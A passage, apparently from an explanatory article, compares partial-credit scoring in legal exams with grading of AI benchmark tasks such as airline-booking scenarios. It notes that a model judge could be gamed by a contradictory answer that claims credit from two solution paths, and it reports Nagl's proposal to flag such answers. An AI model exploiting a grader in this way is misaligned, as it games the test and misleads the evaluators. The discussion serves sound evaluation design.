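If A is worth 4 points and B is worth 6, a candidate who correctly stops after A can get only 4 out of 10. Scoring the answer out of 4 instead would give full marks for less work. The examiner needs a rule that gives both paths a comparable chance to earn points, for example by asking for a fuller argument from candidates who answer no.

For AI models, the airline tasks could have one path for refusing the change and another for the upgrade, if the benchmark's developers decide to allow the upgrade. The second path would check, for instance, that the customer agreed to the higher price. Outputs that follow the original path would keep their scores, so evaluators would rescore only the others. A new path can also create a loophole if the grader gives a contradictory answer credit for the best parts of both paths. Nagl therefore says a model judge must not score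 a contradictory answer on whichever path gives it the most points. He would flag such answers for the examiner, along with answers that take an unforeseen path. He found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths, so it is unclear how reliably model judges would follow them.
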